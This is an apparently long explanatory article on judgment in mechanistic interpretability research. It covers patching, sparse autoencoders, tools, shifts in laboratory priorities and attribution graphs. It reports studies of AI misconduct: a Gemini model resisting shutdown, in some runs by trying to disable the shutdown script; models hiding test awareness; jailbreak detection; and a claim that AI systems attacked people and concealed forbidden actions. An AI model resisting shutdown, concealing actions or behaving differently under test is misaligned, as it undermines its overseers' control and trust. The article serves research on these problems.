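# Researcher judgment in mechanistic interpretability: what the software leaves undecided

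## What interpretability software does and what it leaves to the researcher

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network, but the procedure sets the network's numerical weights, often billions of them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. Testing a model's outputs shows how it behaves on the tested inputs, and mechanistic work looks for the computation behind that behaviour.

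Public software now handles much of the mechanical work in interpretability. With a few lines of code, a researcher can record a model's internal values, change them, or draw a diagram of the steps leading to one output. Practitioner judgment consists of the decisions still left to the researcher: what to study, how to label it, which checks to run and when to stop.

### How a transformer predicts a word

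Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still experiment on, each vector has 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers.

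The vector at each token position, as it changes from layer to layer, is the residual stream. Every layer makes two additions to it. If *h* is the vector entering a layer, then

*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

and *h*″ goes on to the next layer. The attention part consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. At a given position, a head computes a weight for each position up to and including that one, then copies in a mixture of information from the positions with high weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron and compresses the result back to the original size.

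After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Since layers only add to the residual stream, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything the heads and MLPs wrote, apart from some rescaling. A researcher can therefore ask how much one head contributed to the logit of one token.

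### Features, circuits and sparse dictionaries

Many individual neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have largely moved to studying features instead. A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that appears to stand for something, such as "Texas" or "this text is Python code". Barez and colleagues count something as a feature only if its activity predicts when the concept is present and changing that activity changes the related behaviour.

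A circuit is a set of model parts and the connections between them that together produce a behaviour. Some researchers look for circuits made of heads and MLPs that account for a task across many prompts, while others trace features on a single prompt. Neither "circuit" nor "feature" has a sharp boundary. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda calls a feature "a fuzzy and non-rigorous idea" and describes "circuit" in much the same way.

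One proposed reason for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A space of 768 dimensions can hold only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly so. A network could represent each concept with one of these directions, with a little interference between them, and every neuron would then help represent many concepts. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can also arise in a network with enough neurons for all its features, and methods that assume superposition can find readable features even when there is no superposition.

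The most common of those methods is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations (its internal values on a given input) as a few active features from a large dictionary. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the general form:

*z* = *f*(*W*enc *h* + *b*enc)

*ĥ* = *W*dec *z* + *b*dec

Here *h* is the model's activation vector and *z* is a much longer list, often at least 32 times as long, in which nearly all entries are zero. Each entry of *z* is one feature. Training adjusts the two matrices *W* and the two offsets *b* so that the output *ĥ* is close to *h* while few entries of *z* are active. The resulting features are identified only by number. To name one, a person or a language model reads the passages on which it is most active, usually along with the output tokens it makes more or less likely.

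A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it approximates the layer's computation instead of reconstructing activations. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. They then used the transcoders to trace circuits through MLP layers. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads at one layer and can write to all later ones.

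### Changing a model to see what matters

A feature or an attention head can be active without affecting the model's answer, so researchers intervene on it to test whether it does. A common test case is the indirect object identification (IOI) task, where the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the correct next word is "Mary".

The usual measure on this task is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, so the measure isolates the choice between the two names. It doesn't show whether a word like "the" has a higher logit than both names.

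In ablation, the simpler intervention, the researcher removes a part's activity, for example by setting it to zero, and runs the model again. Later layers may never receive a zero there in normal use, so a drop in performance may only reflect the disruption caused by an unusual value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend activation patching instead in most situations. Patching replaces a part's activity with activity recorded on another prompt. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining these methods to non-experts, reduces the experiment to two prompts and three runs of the model.

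The numbers in this example are invented. On the sentence above, the clean prompt, the model gives "Mary" a logit of 17.0 and "John" 13.5, a difference of +3.5. The ratio of the two probabilities is *e* to the power of the difference, so "Mary" is about 33 times as likely as "John". The corrupted prompt swaps one name: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Now "John" is correct, and the difference is −3.0. In the third run, the researcher uses the corrupted prompt but replaces one attention head's output at the last position with that head's output from the clean run. The difference is then +0.2.

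Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the score for such a patch as the measure after patching minus the measure before:

0.2 − (−3.0) = 3.2

The full gap between the prompts is 6.5, so this one head restores about 49% of it. The head evidently carries information that distinguishes the two prompts, but the researcher can't tell from this number whether that information is a name, a position in the sentence or a signal that a word has appeared twice.

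Copying clean activity into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activity into the clean run (noising) tests whether the part is necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two are not symmetric. If another head can supply the same information, noising the head in the example might lower the difference by only 0.6, and a researcher who ran only that test might dismiss the head.

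The choice of measure also affects the result. If the patch had reached −0.2 instead of +0.2, a count of changed answers would have recorded no effect, although the model would have moved almost as far. This is one reason Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, prefer logit difference to accuracy. Probability, another possible measure, exaggerates effects near a threshold. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual questions. When they corrupted the prompt by substituting another subject, their ratio for the prominence of the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. When they used random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

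### What the tools return and what they ask for

TransformerLens, a library that Nanda created, is a common starting point. It can load more than 9,000 open models and returns the logits and internal activations for a prompt. Users can attach functions that edit, remove or replace any activation during a run, which is enough to do patching. They also choose whether to simplify a model's weights when loading it. Older versions did this by default, folding in the normalisation step and centring some values. Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the new loading method leaves the weights unchanged unless the user asks otherwise, so switching a script to this method can change the activation values it reports for the same model.

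SAE libraries return a trained dictionary and some statistics about it. The statistics listed in Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the documentation of the SAELens library, include reconstruction error, sparsity, the share of variance explained and the number of dead features, which never activate. These describe how well the dictionary compresses activations, but not whether its features correspond to anything the model uses. *Training Sparse Autoencoders* says of one architecture that a better score for variance explained does not necessarily mean a better SAE, and warns that the default settings may not be optimal.

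The circuit-tracer library computes an attribution graph from a single prompt. The graph is a diagram showing which features contributed to which others and to the output token. The library returns a table of the direct effects among input tokens, features, output tokens and error nodes, which hold the activity that the transcoders failed to reproduce. The user can then prune the graph, group features and change their values. Two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the library's development. Anthropic published it with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) and included some graphs that its own researchers had not yet analysed, inviting others to study them.

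Neuronpedia is a website that offers the same tracing without code for a few small models. It stores and shares graphs, and it labels features with descriptions written by a language model. Those labels depend on the labelling method, and the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, describes a newer method that the team built to fix problems with its existing one. For one model, Qwen3-1.7B, Neuronpedia can also draw graphs with features for attention, which the standard graphs leave out.

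The table lists the main settings. Its circuit-tracer defaults are for version 0.5.0, as listed on the *circuit-tracer* page of PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

| Task | What the user sets | Default or example |
|---|---|---|
| Patching with TransformerLens | Prompt pair, part and position to patch, direction of the patch, measure, weight processing | Weight processing is off in the new loading method; the user supplies the rest |
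| Training an SAE with SAELens | Model, layer, text dataset, amount of text, architecture, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or number of active features, learning rate, random seed | 100 active features for the BatchTopK architecture; the tutorial uses 16,384 features and seed 42 |
| Drawing a graph with circuit-tracer | Prompt, transcoder set, number of output tokens to explain, maximum number of features, share of influence to keep when pruning | Up to 10 output tokens, or enough to cover 95% of the probability; 7,500 features; 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges |
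| Testing a graph with circuit-tracer | Layer, position, feature, new value | None; the user supplies all four |

Researchers still have to choose settings even when the software provides defaults. The example code in Hanna and colleagues' paper prunes edges at 0.95, while the packaged version uses 0.98. For Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, the package page offers three transcoder sets, two of them CLTs with 426,000 and 2.5 million features. In one demonstration on that model, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the activity of "Texas" features by −4 and set "California" features to 10 times their original value, in layers 16 to 21. They explain why they chose those layers but not why they chose the two multipliers.

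### Four decisions that remain

The tools leave the researcher to decide what to investigate, whether a pattern is real, what a graph means and when an explanation is complete enough.

All of these programs start from a model and text that a person has chosen. Hanna and colleagues note that circuit research has barely touched subjects such as social biases and reasoning, and that nobody has used circuits to study refusals or jailbreaks systematically. The library doesn't rank these subjects by importance or by how likely they are to have a clear answer.

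A researcher has to decide whether the software's output reflects the model or is an artifact of the method, the data or the settings, because the code runs the same way in both cases. Lan and colleagues point out that a corrupted prompt can push a model into states it would not normally enter, which produces large patching scores for parts that do not matter.

The meaning of a graph depends heavily on how researchers label its features and which ones they merge into a supernode, a group they treat as one. Hanna and colleagues call both steps "highly manual" and add that nobody yet knows how to combine graphs for many prompts into one account of a task. Careful researchers can also reach incompatible conclusions. Lan and colleagues cite two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly correct but could not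 be compared directly because their methods differed.

The researcher also decides when to stop the analysis. Barez and colleagues observe that an analysis can find a pathway that affects the output and still miss others that contribute to it. The software measures how much a given set of parts explains, and the researcher judges whether that is enough to support the claim.

### Tacit skill and written rules

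Knowledge is tacit when a skilled person can use it without having put it into words, as when an experienced researcher glances at a patching plot and suspects a problem with the corrupted prompt. It becomes codified when someone writes it down as a rule that others can follow, such as "run the same method on a network with random weights". Lan and colleagues think that much of the field's skill is still tacit, and that experienced practitioners may notice problems informally but have no standard process for recording them.

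Researchers disagree about how much of this judgment they can or should replace at present. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn argue that interpretability is too young to rely mainly on numbers, since even the idea of a feature is still in dispute. They worry that researchers will carefully measure something that does not track the property they care about. In their own work, a change to dictionary training looked promising in summary statistics until they inspected the features by eye. Instead of significance tests, they propose looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that neither noise nor the measuring instrument could have produced it. They also say that it is extremely easy to fool oneself with qualitative work.

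Others want statistics and written standards. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a test against explicit alternatives, such as the same network with random weights. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want authors to state whether a claim is causal and which assumptions it rests on. They examined 10 papers, not chosen at random, and found none with a section on those assumptions. A second check of 30 papers by two human coders gave broadly similar results, although the exact counts for some items depended on the coding rules. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four common families of methods, including SAEs, on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction, and finds that none meets all three standards.

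The two sides agree more than their proposals suggest. Olah and Jermyn support quantitative work where researchers know what a number means. Lan and colleagues, who call for guidelines, describe the field's free-form beginnings as healthy and do not want a checklist treated as proof of correctness. The two sides disagree about when to introduce written rules, and about whether researchers already understand their measures well enough to let such rules override an experienced researcher's judgment.

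## Choosing what to investigate: two laboratories change direction

A team can spend a year or more on the research problem it chooses. In 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of its time on SAEs, as part of a larger goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It cut back its SAE research in March 2025, and in December 2025 it announced that it had given up the larger goal too. Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in December 2026. Both teams published their reasons, and Google DeepMind also published the experiments behind its first decision.

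### A test of SAEs on harmful prompts

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers cannot check an SAE's dictionary against one. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, looked for a test that made no reference to interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs would one day help with hard problems, such as detecting whether a model is only pretending to be aligned, SAEs should already be competitive on some easier task.

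The task they chose was to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, even when the prompt contains a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to get a model past its safety training. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples. It computes a score from the activation vector *h*:

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

A sparse SAE probe uses only *k* of the SAE's features *z*, where *k* can be as low as 1:

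*s* = Σ *w*ᵢ *z*ᵢ + *b*, summed over the *k* chosen features

The team expected the linear probe to do better on prompts similar to its training examples and the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe can use any direction in the activations, including directions that reflect accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few readable concepts should have less opportunity to rely on such differences.

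For training, the team used harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, both public collections, and added four jailbreaks to the harmful prompts. It also turned harmful requests into harmless ones that still looked dangerous, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The out-of-distribution test used prompts from other collections, with two new jailbreaks and two new ways of making harmful requests harmless. There were 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test. The probes took their input from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model.

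The team scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training set. With about 20 features, SAE probes fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

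In the detailed results, using five or more SAE features closed most of the gap with the linear probe, and the best single feature from an improved SAE came close to the linear probe in some cases. Still, the SAE probes had no advantage where the team had most expected one.

Smith and colleagues then checked whether their comparison had been unfair to SAEs. Their SAEs had been trained on ordinary documents rather than conversations, so the team trained them further on chat data, which closed about half the gap. Retraining from scratch on chat data made no clear further difference. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction *ĥ* instead of *h*. This lowered the score by only 0.0018 on new prompts of the familiar kind, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the improved SAE. The SAE was evidently discarding information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

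SAEs did help the team find faults in its data. One of the features that best separated the two training collections appeared to respond to question marks, and the team found that only the harmless collection contained questions. It cleaned the data before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this tilts the comparison against SAEs, since a linear probe trained on the original data might have learned to detect question marks.

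### How much a negative result should count

The experiment did not establish the cause of the failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and then even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. The SAE might also have learned the right concepts imprecisely or missed some, and better training could fix either fault. Or the SAE may represent accidental patterns as clearly as real ones, so a sparse probe would not favor the real ones. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of these causes, and by the end they were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

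They called the result disheartening but not enough on its own to justify a change of direction. They also relied on other groups' negative results on unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), steering (changing behaviour by adding a vector to the activations) and probing. The probing results came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which found that simple methods could match SAEs even at spotting accidental correlations and poor data. The researchers had wanted SAEs to win, but a post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes how SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative.

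These studies were not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both the Google DeepMind post and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. Researchers at Anthropic, however, had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse, where the harmful content may be spread through a prompt.

The team based its decision on the overall record of SAEs, arguing that if they were a major advance, it should not have been so hard to find convincing cases where they beat simpler methods. It kept SAEs for exploratory work and turned to other subjects, including models deliberately trained to deceive. It also suggested that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

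Later work supports the team's distrust of the usual statistics. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Other researchers have returned to individual neurons, which Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, considers legible without SAEs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. Researchers who already know what they want to detect still seem better off using labelled examples.

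### Proxy tasks and simple methods

By December 2025 the team had turned this experience into general advice. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, with Nanda as first author, recommends starting from a goal that would help artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broadly human-level abilities) turn out well. The team calls this goal a North Star. Because AGI does not exist yet, researchers then choose a proxy task, an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards the goal.

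A researcher can check a proxy task by asking whether success on it would be evidence of progress toward the goal. Lowering reconstruction error failed this check. The Google DeepMind team had reduced the error, but could not say what a lower, non-zero error implied about the uses of SAEs, or how low it needed to go. In hindsight, the team thinks it learned little about its main question in the first six months of this work.

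Google DeepMind's leading example of a better choice comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. A group led by Jack Lindsey used the difference between a pair of contrasting prompts to compute a vector for this awareness. When they subtracted the vector from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple vector, although Google DeepMind would have predicted that they would make such steering easier. Google DeepMind also notes that the vector might contain concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused the misaligned behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts that this happened but considers it important to check.

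The example also illustrates comparative advantage, the advice to choose problems where interpretability researchers have skills that others lack. The usual remedy is to make tests more realistic, but this is hard when a model can recognise text written by another model. Interpretability researchers can instead work with the model's activations. The team also counts careful investigation of a single behaviour as an advantage, along with experience in testing rival hypotheses when nobody knows the right answer.

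Once researchers have chosen a problem, Google DeepMind wants them to try the simplest methods first, even if they chose it because they expected to need complex ones. The simple methods include changing the prompt, training a probe and reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A new technique is worth developing only after these have failed.

The team limits the time spent on open-ended exploration, aiming to learn within two weeks whether a direction is working. Without a proxy task, it advises extending this period at most once. By the end, a researcher should have a prediction that can be tested without relying only on interpretability concepts.

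In one project of this kind, researchers compared a reasoning model with its base model. The two models' predictions differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to reconsider. The base model could also reconsider fairly well when given the word "Wait". The researchers guessed that training had mainly taught the reasoning model when to reconsider. To test this, they let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

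Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would do well on a test made of such cases but miss strategic deception. The advice is to keep looking for ways that performance on the task could fail to reflect progress toward the goal, which again requires judgment.

### Why a Gemini model avoided shutdown

The Google DeepMind team's clearest example of a simple method working is *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. One explanation was that the models had acquired a drive to preserve themselves.

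Google DeepMind built a similar environment for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model fetches maths problems one at a time with the command next_task, and must submit all the answers at the end. The third call returns a warning that the next call will shut the machine down. If the model makes that call anyway, it can't submit its answers.

The researchers read what Gemini wrote immediately after the warning. In the version where they had told it in advance to allow a shutdown, every time it failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task or at least save its progress. This suggested that two instructions conflicted, so the researchers tested the idea by changing the instructions. They ran each version for 1,000 episodes.

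| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown requested after the answers are in | 100% |

Google DeepMind counted anything except an immediate call to next_task as non-compliance, including an attempt to submit answers early. The 7% compliance rate therefore does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of episodes. In the second version, the failures ranged from listing the files to trying to disable or rename the shutdown script.

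Besides changing the order of priority, the third version of the instructions clarified that Gemini should keep calling next_task, because it had sometimes stopped issuing commands as a way to accept shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from that clarification.

The last two versions are the strongest evidence against a powerful survival drive, which should have produced resistance both when the model faced replacement and when it had no work left to protect. The clarified instructions also eliminated resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, over 500 episodes. Even so, zero cases of resistance in 1,000 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference for self-preservation could remain and that resistance could return in a modified environment. Gemini's reasoning also often raised the possibility that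 the shutdown message was part of a puzzle, so its behaviour may not show what it would do under a real threat.

Palisade's own clearer prompts reduced shutdown resistance but did not eliminate it, and they were less effective when Google DeepMind tried them. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. It confirms that the wording and position of the instructions matter, and its title attributes the behaviour to unfinished tasks.

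Critics accepted the measurements but disputed their significance. One reader of Google DeepMind's post argued in a comment that an explicit instruction can outweigh a model's reason for avoiding shutdown without removing that reason. On this view, a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths is already reasoning in the way that worries safety researchers, since shutdown would interrupt almost any goal. A reply distinguished this from a general tendency, produced by training, to stay running regardless of the task. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that Palisade's environment reveals the general tendency. It provides much less evidence about how often models will resist shutdown to finish a task when the prompt doesn't address the conflict.

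Reading and prompting were enough here because the question was narrow and Gemini's output included the relevant considerations. Studying the model's activations would have taken a lot of work, and the team would still have needed the prompt experiments to test the resulting explanation.

### Research taste

Nanda uses the term "research taste" for the intuitions and judgments that guide decisions with no obvious right answer. Choosing a problem is the most visible of these decisions, but taste also guides the later work of exploring, testing an explanation and deciding what to report. Researchers also use it for smaller choices, such as which prompts to trace.

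During exploration, the main decision is which anomalies to pursue. Nanda looks for unexpected structure that suggests further experiments, and asks whether a surprising result could be an artifact. When testing an explanation, a researcher has to predict whether an experiment will be conclusive. In Nanda's account, a good experiment isolates the factor in question instead of leaving many other explanations open. Moving the shutdown request to the end of the maths task was a good experiment by this standard, because full compliance would be expected if the conflict explanation were right, but not if the model had a strong survival drive.

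Nanda thinks taste is mostly learned, and compares learning it to training a neural network on very little data. A researcher may find out within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but may wait months or years to learn whether a problem was worth choosing. Nanda suggests that researchers can learn faster by predicting a mentor's answer before asking, and by recording predictions about their projects and later working out why any were wrong. Nanda also suggests checking gut feelings against explicit knowledge, such as how transformers work and what each method can show.

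Deciding to abandon a project is difficult because confidence helps researchers keep working through failed experiments. But Nanda observes that they generally become confident long before their intuitions become accurate. Nanda advises them to keep going with conviction while regularly stepping back to consider whether the evidence still supports the idea.

The two-week limit makes some of this advice a written rule, although Google DeepMind allows exceptions. Lindsey's group at Anthropic supported a project that began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and spent a month or two without a definite goal. The researchers eventually found that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to correspond to the model's assistant character. They then devised tests, such as whether strengthening that direction makes a model harder to jailbreak. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful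 for checking a result but not especially helpful while looking for one. Google DeepMind thinks the group's taste and early access to new models justify looser limits. It expects that many readers have neither advantage, though there is no written rule for identifying those who do.

### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, reports that over the past year the team moved substantially towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models do not express in words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think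 and generalise.

Google DeepMind had cited disappointing progress as well as new opportunities. Lindsey emphasises a growing need for the work. Claude and other systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

Another reason is that written reasoning may become a less reliable guide. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens the case for stopping once a simple method appears to work. A study like the one on Gemini's shutdown behaviour would be harder with a model that didn't state its reasons, and a researcher might not notice that an important reason was missing.

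Anthropic had already used one alternative to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. In the audit, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had internally classified the situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee true descriptions, so the researchers corroborated the findings with other methods. They also had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the tool outperformed the alternatives. Google DeepMind had found this kind of evidence lacking for SAEs.

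### The case for full understanding

Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability "probably dead", in the words of Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, by contrast defends the attempt to understand networks fully in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal essay published four days after Google DeepMind's.

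Gao first argues that some questions, such as whether a model is scheming, are hard to settle by watching the model's behaviour. Gao compares current practice to debugging software by printing out a few values at a time. With a proper debugger, a programmer can see many mistaken assumptions at once. Gao's second argument is that future AI may differ greatly from today's models, and researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

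Gao also argues that ambitious research does get feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's activity with what its written explanation predicts and measure how much the model's performance drops. They can test a circuit by altering everything that should be irrelevant if the explanation is correct. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao can think of, so the field uses weaker tests and can measure progress by moving to stricter ones. But a stricter test makes a result look no more impressive than earlier circuits, so researchers have little incentive to adopt it.

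The main evidence comes from OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, new models in which most weights are zero, so each part has few connections. Gao compares them with the 2022 circuit for the IOI task, in which a model chooses between "Mary" and "John". That circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, and leaves the MLPs unexplained. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day.

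OpenAI's test of these circuits was also somewhat stricter, because the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity over general training text. The earlier work used averages over task prompts, which can preserve information about the task. The comparison has an important limit because OpenAI built models that are easier to interpret rather than explaining an existing one. Gao expects researchers can extend the techniques to existing models, but accepts that the approach itself can't scale to the largest ones. The hope is that a fully understood small model would reveal patterns that make the next model easier to understand.

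One critic replied in the comments that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The critic saw little reason to call the aim ambitious if it is only to find an explanation more reliable than the alternatives. Another commenter supported Gao, arguing that pragmatic methods have limits. When developers use a warning signal from inside a model to improve the model, they may also make the signal harder to detect, and a deeper understanding might withstand this better. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) takes a middle position. It credits the pragmatic side with grounding its work in real behaviour but argues that both sides miss something.

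### Evidence that a choice was right

A laboratory cannot repeat a year working on a different problem and compare the results. The SAE experiment came closest to a fair test of a research choice, because the team had a prediction that could fail and a strong alternative method to compare against. The result is evidence against using SAEs to detect known concepts, but it has little bearing on whether anyone can eventually reverse-engineer a network. Google DeepMind needs other arguments for moving away from that goal, such as the persistent error in SAE reconstructions and the tendency of models to compensate when researchers remove a component.

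Google DeepMind believes its pragmatic approach has already proved more promising, but it supports this with selected successes rather than a count of successful and failed projects under each approach. Anthropic's later move adds only a little evidence, because the two teams exchange ideas. Lindsey commented on a draft of the Google DeepMind essay, and the essay's leading example is Anthropic's own work. Laboratories that release similar products also face similar pressure to explain incidents, whatever the long-term value of other research.

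The evidence for the pragmatic choice would be stronger if its methods still worked on later models with little adjustment. If researchers had to find a new way to suppress test awareness for every model, success on Sonnet 4.5 would have been a poor guide to success on later models. A circuit from an ordinary model that passed one of Gao's strictest tests would be significant new evidence for the ambitious choice, since no method has scored above zero on them.

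Another commenter on the Google DeepMind essay objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. If a few unpredictable discoveries account for most of the value of basic research, several years without a useful result would be weak evidence against it. Google DeepMind concedes that this might be true and that its own members disagree about how much undirected work to support. It still recommends more pragmatism because it thinks researchers already favour curiosity-driven work, though it cannot easily tell how many are attempting full reverse-engineering.

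## Reading one attribution graph from output to input

Once a researcher has chosen a behaviour to study, tools such as circuit-tracer can draw an attribution graph for a prompt that shows it. The researcher then has to interpret the graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the process on the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which names a fictional organisation. A small 18-layer research model at Anthropic completes it with "DAG".

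### Building the graph

An attribution graph describes a stand-in for the model. In this replacement model, features from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) take the place of the MLP neurons. If *x*(*l*) is the residual stream at layer *l*, the CLT computes that layer's features *a*(*l*) and an estimate *ŷ*(*l*) of the MLP's output:

*a*(*l*) = JumpReLU(*W*enc(*l*) *x*(*l*))

*ŷ*(*l*) = Σ *W*dec(*k*→*l*) *a*(*k*), summed over layers *k* = 1 to *l*

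JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, which leaves few features active at once. The largest CLT for this model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active on an average token.

When the researchers ran the replacement model on its own, its most likely next token matched the original model's only half the time. The test used tokens that the original model had predicted correctly, but with less than 80% confidence. To match the original more closely, they correct the replacement model for each prompt. They add back whatever the CLT failed to reproduce, as error nodes. They also freeze the attention patterns (which positions each head reads from) and the normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model matches the original's activations and output on that prompt exactly. The correction forces this match, so the match is not evidence that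 the two models reach "DAG" by the same steps.

With those parts frozen, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is

edge(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*)

Here *a*(*s*) is the source's activation on this prompt, and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the linear weight from source to target, summed over every path through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose a "Digital" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say D" feature. The edge between them is then 4 × 0.5 = 2.

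Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one stops there. The graph includes the information that attention heads moved between positions, but not why they moved it, because attention is frozen.

### Choosing how much to keep

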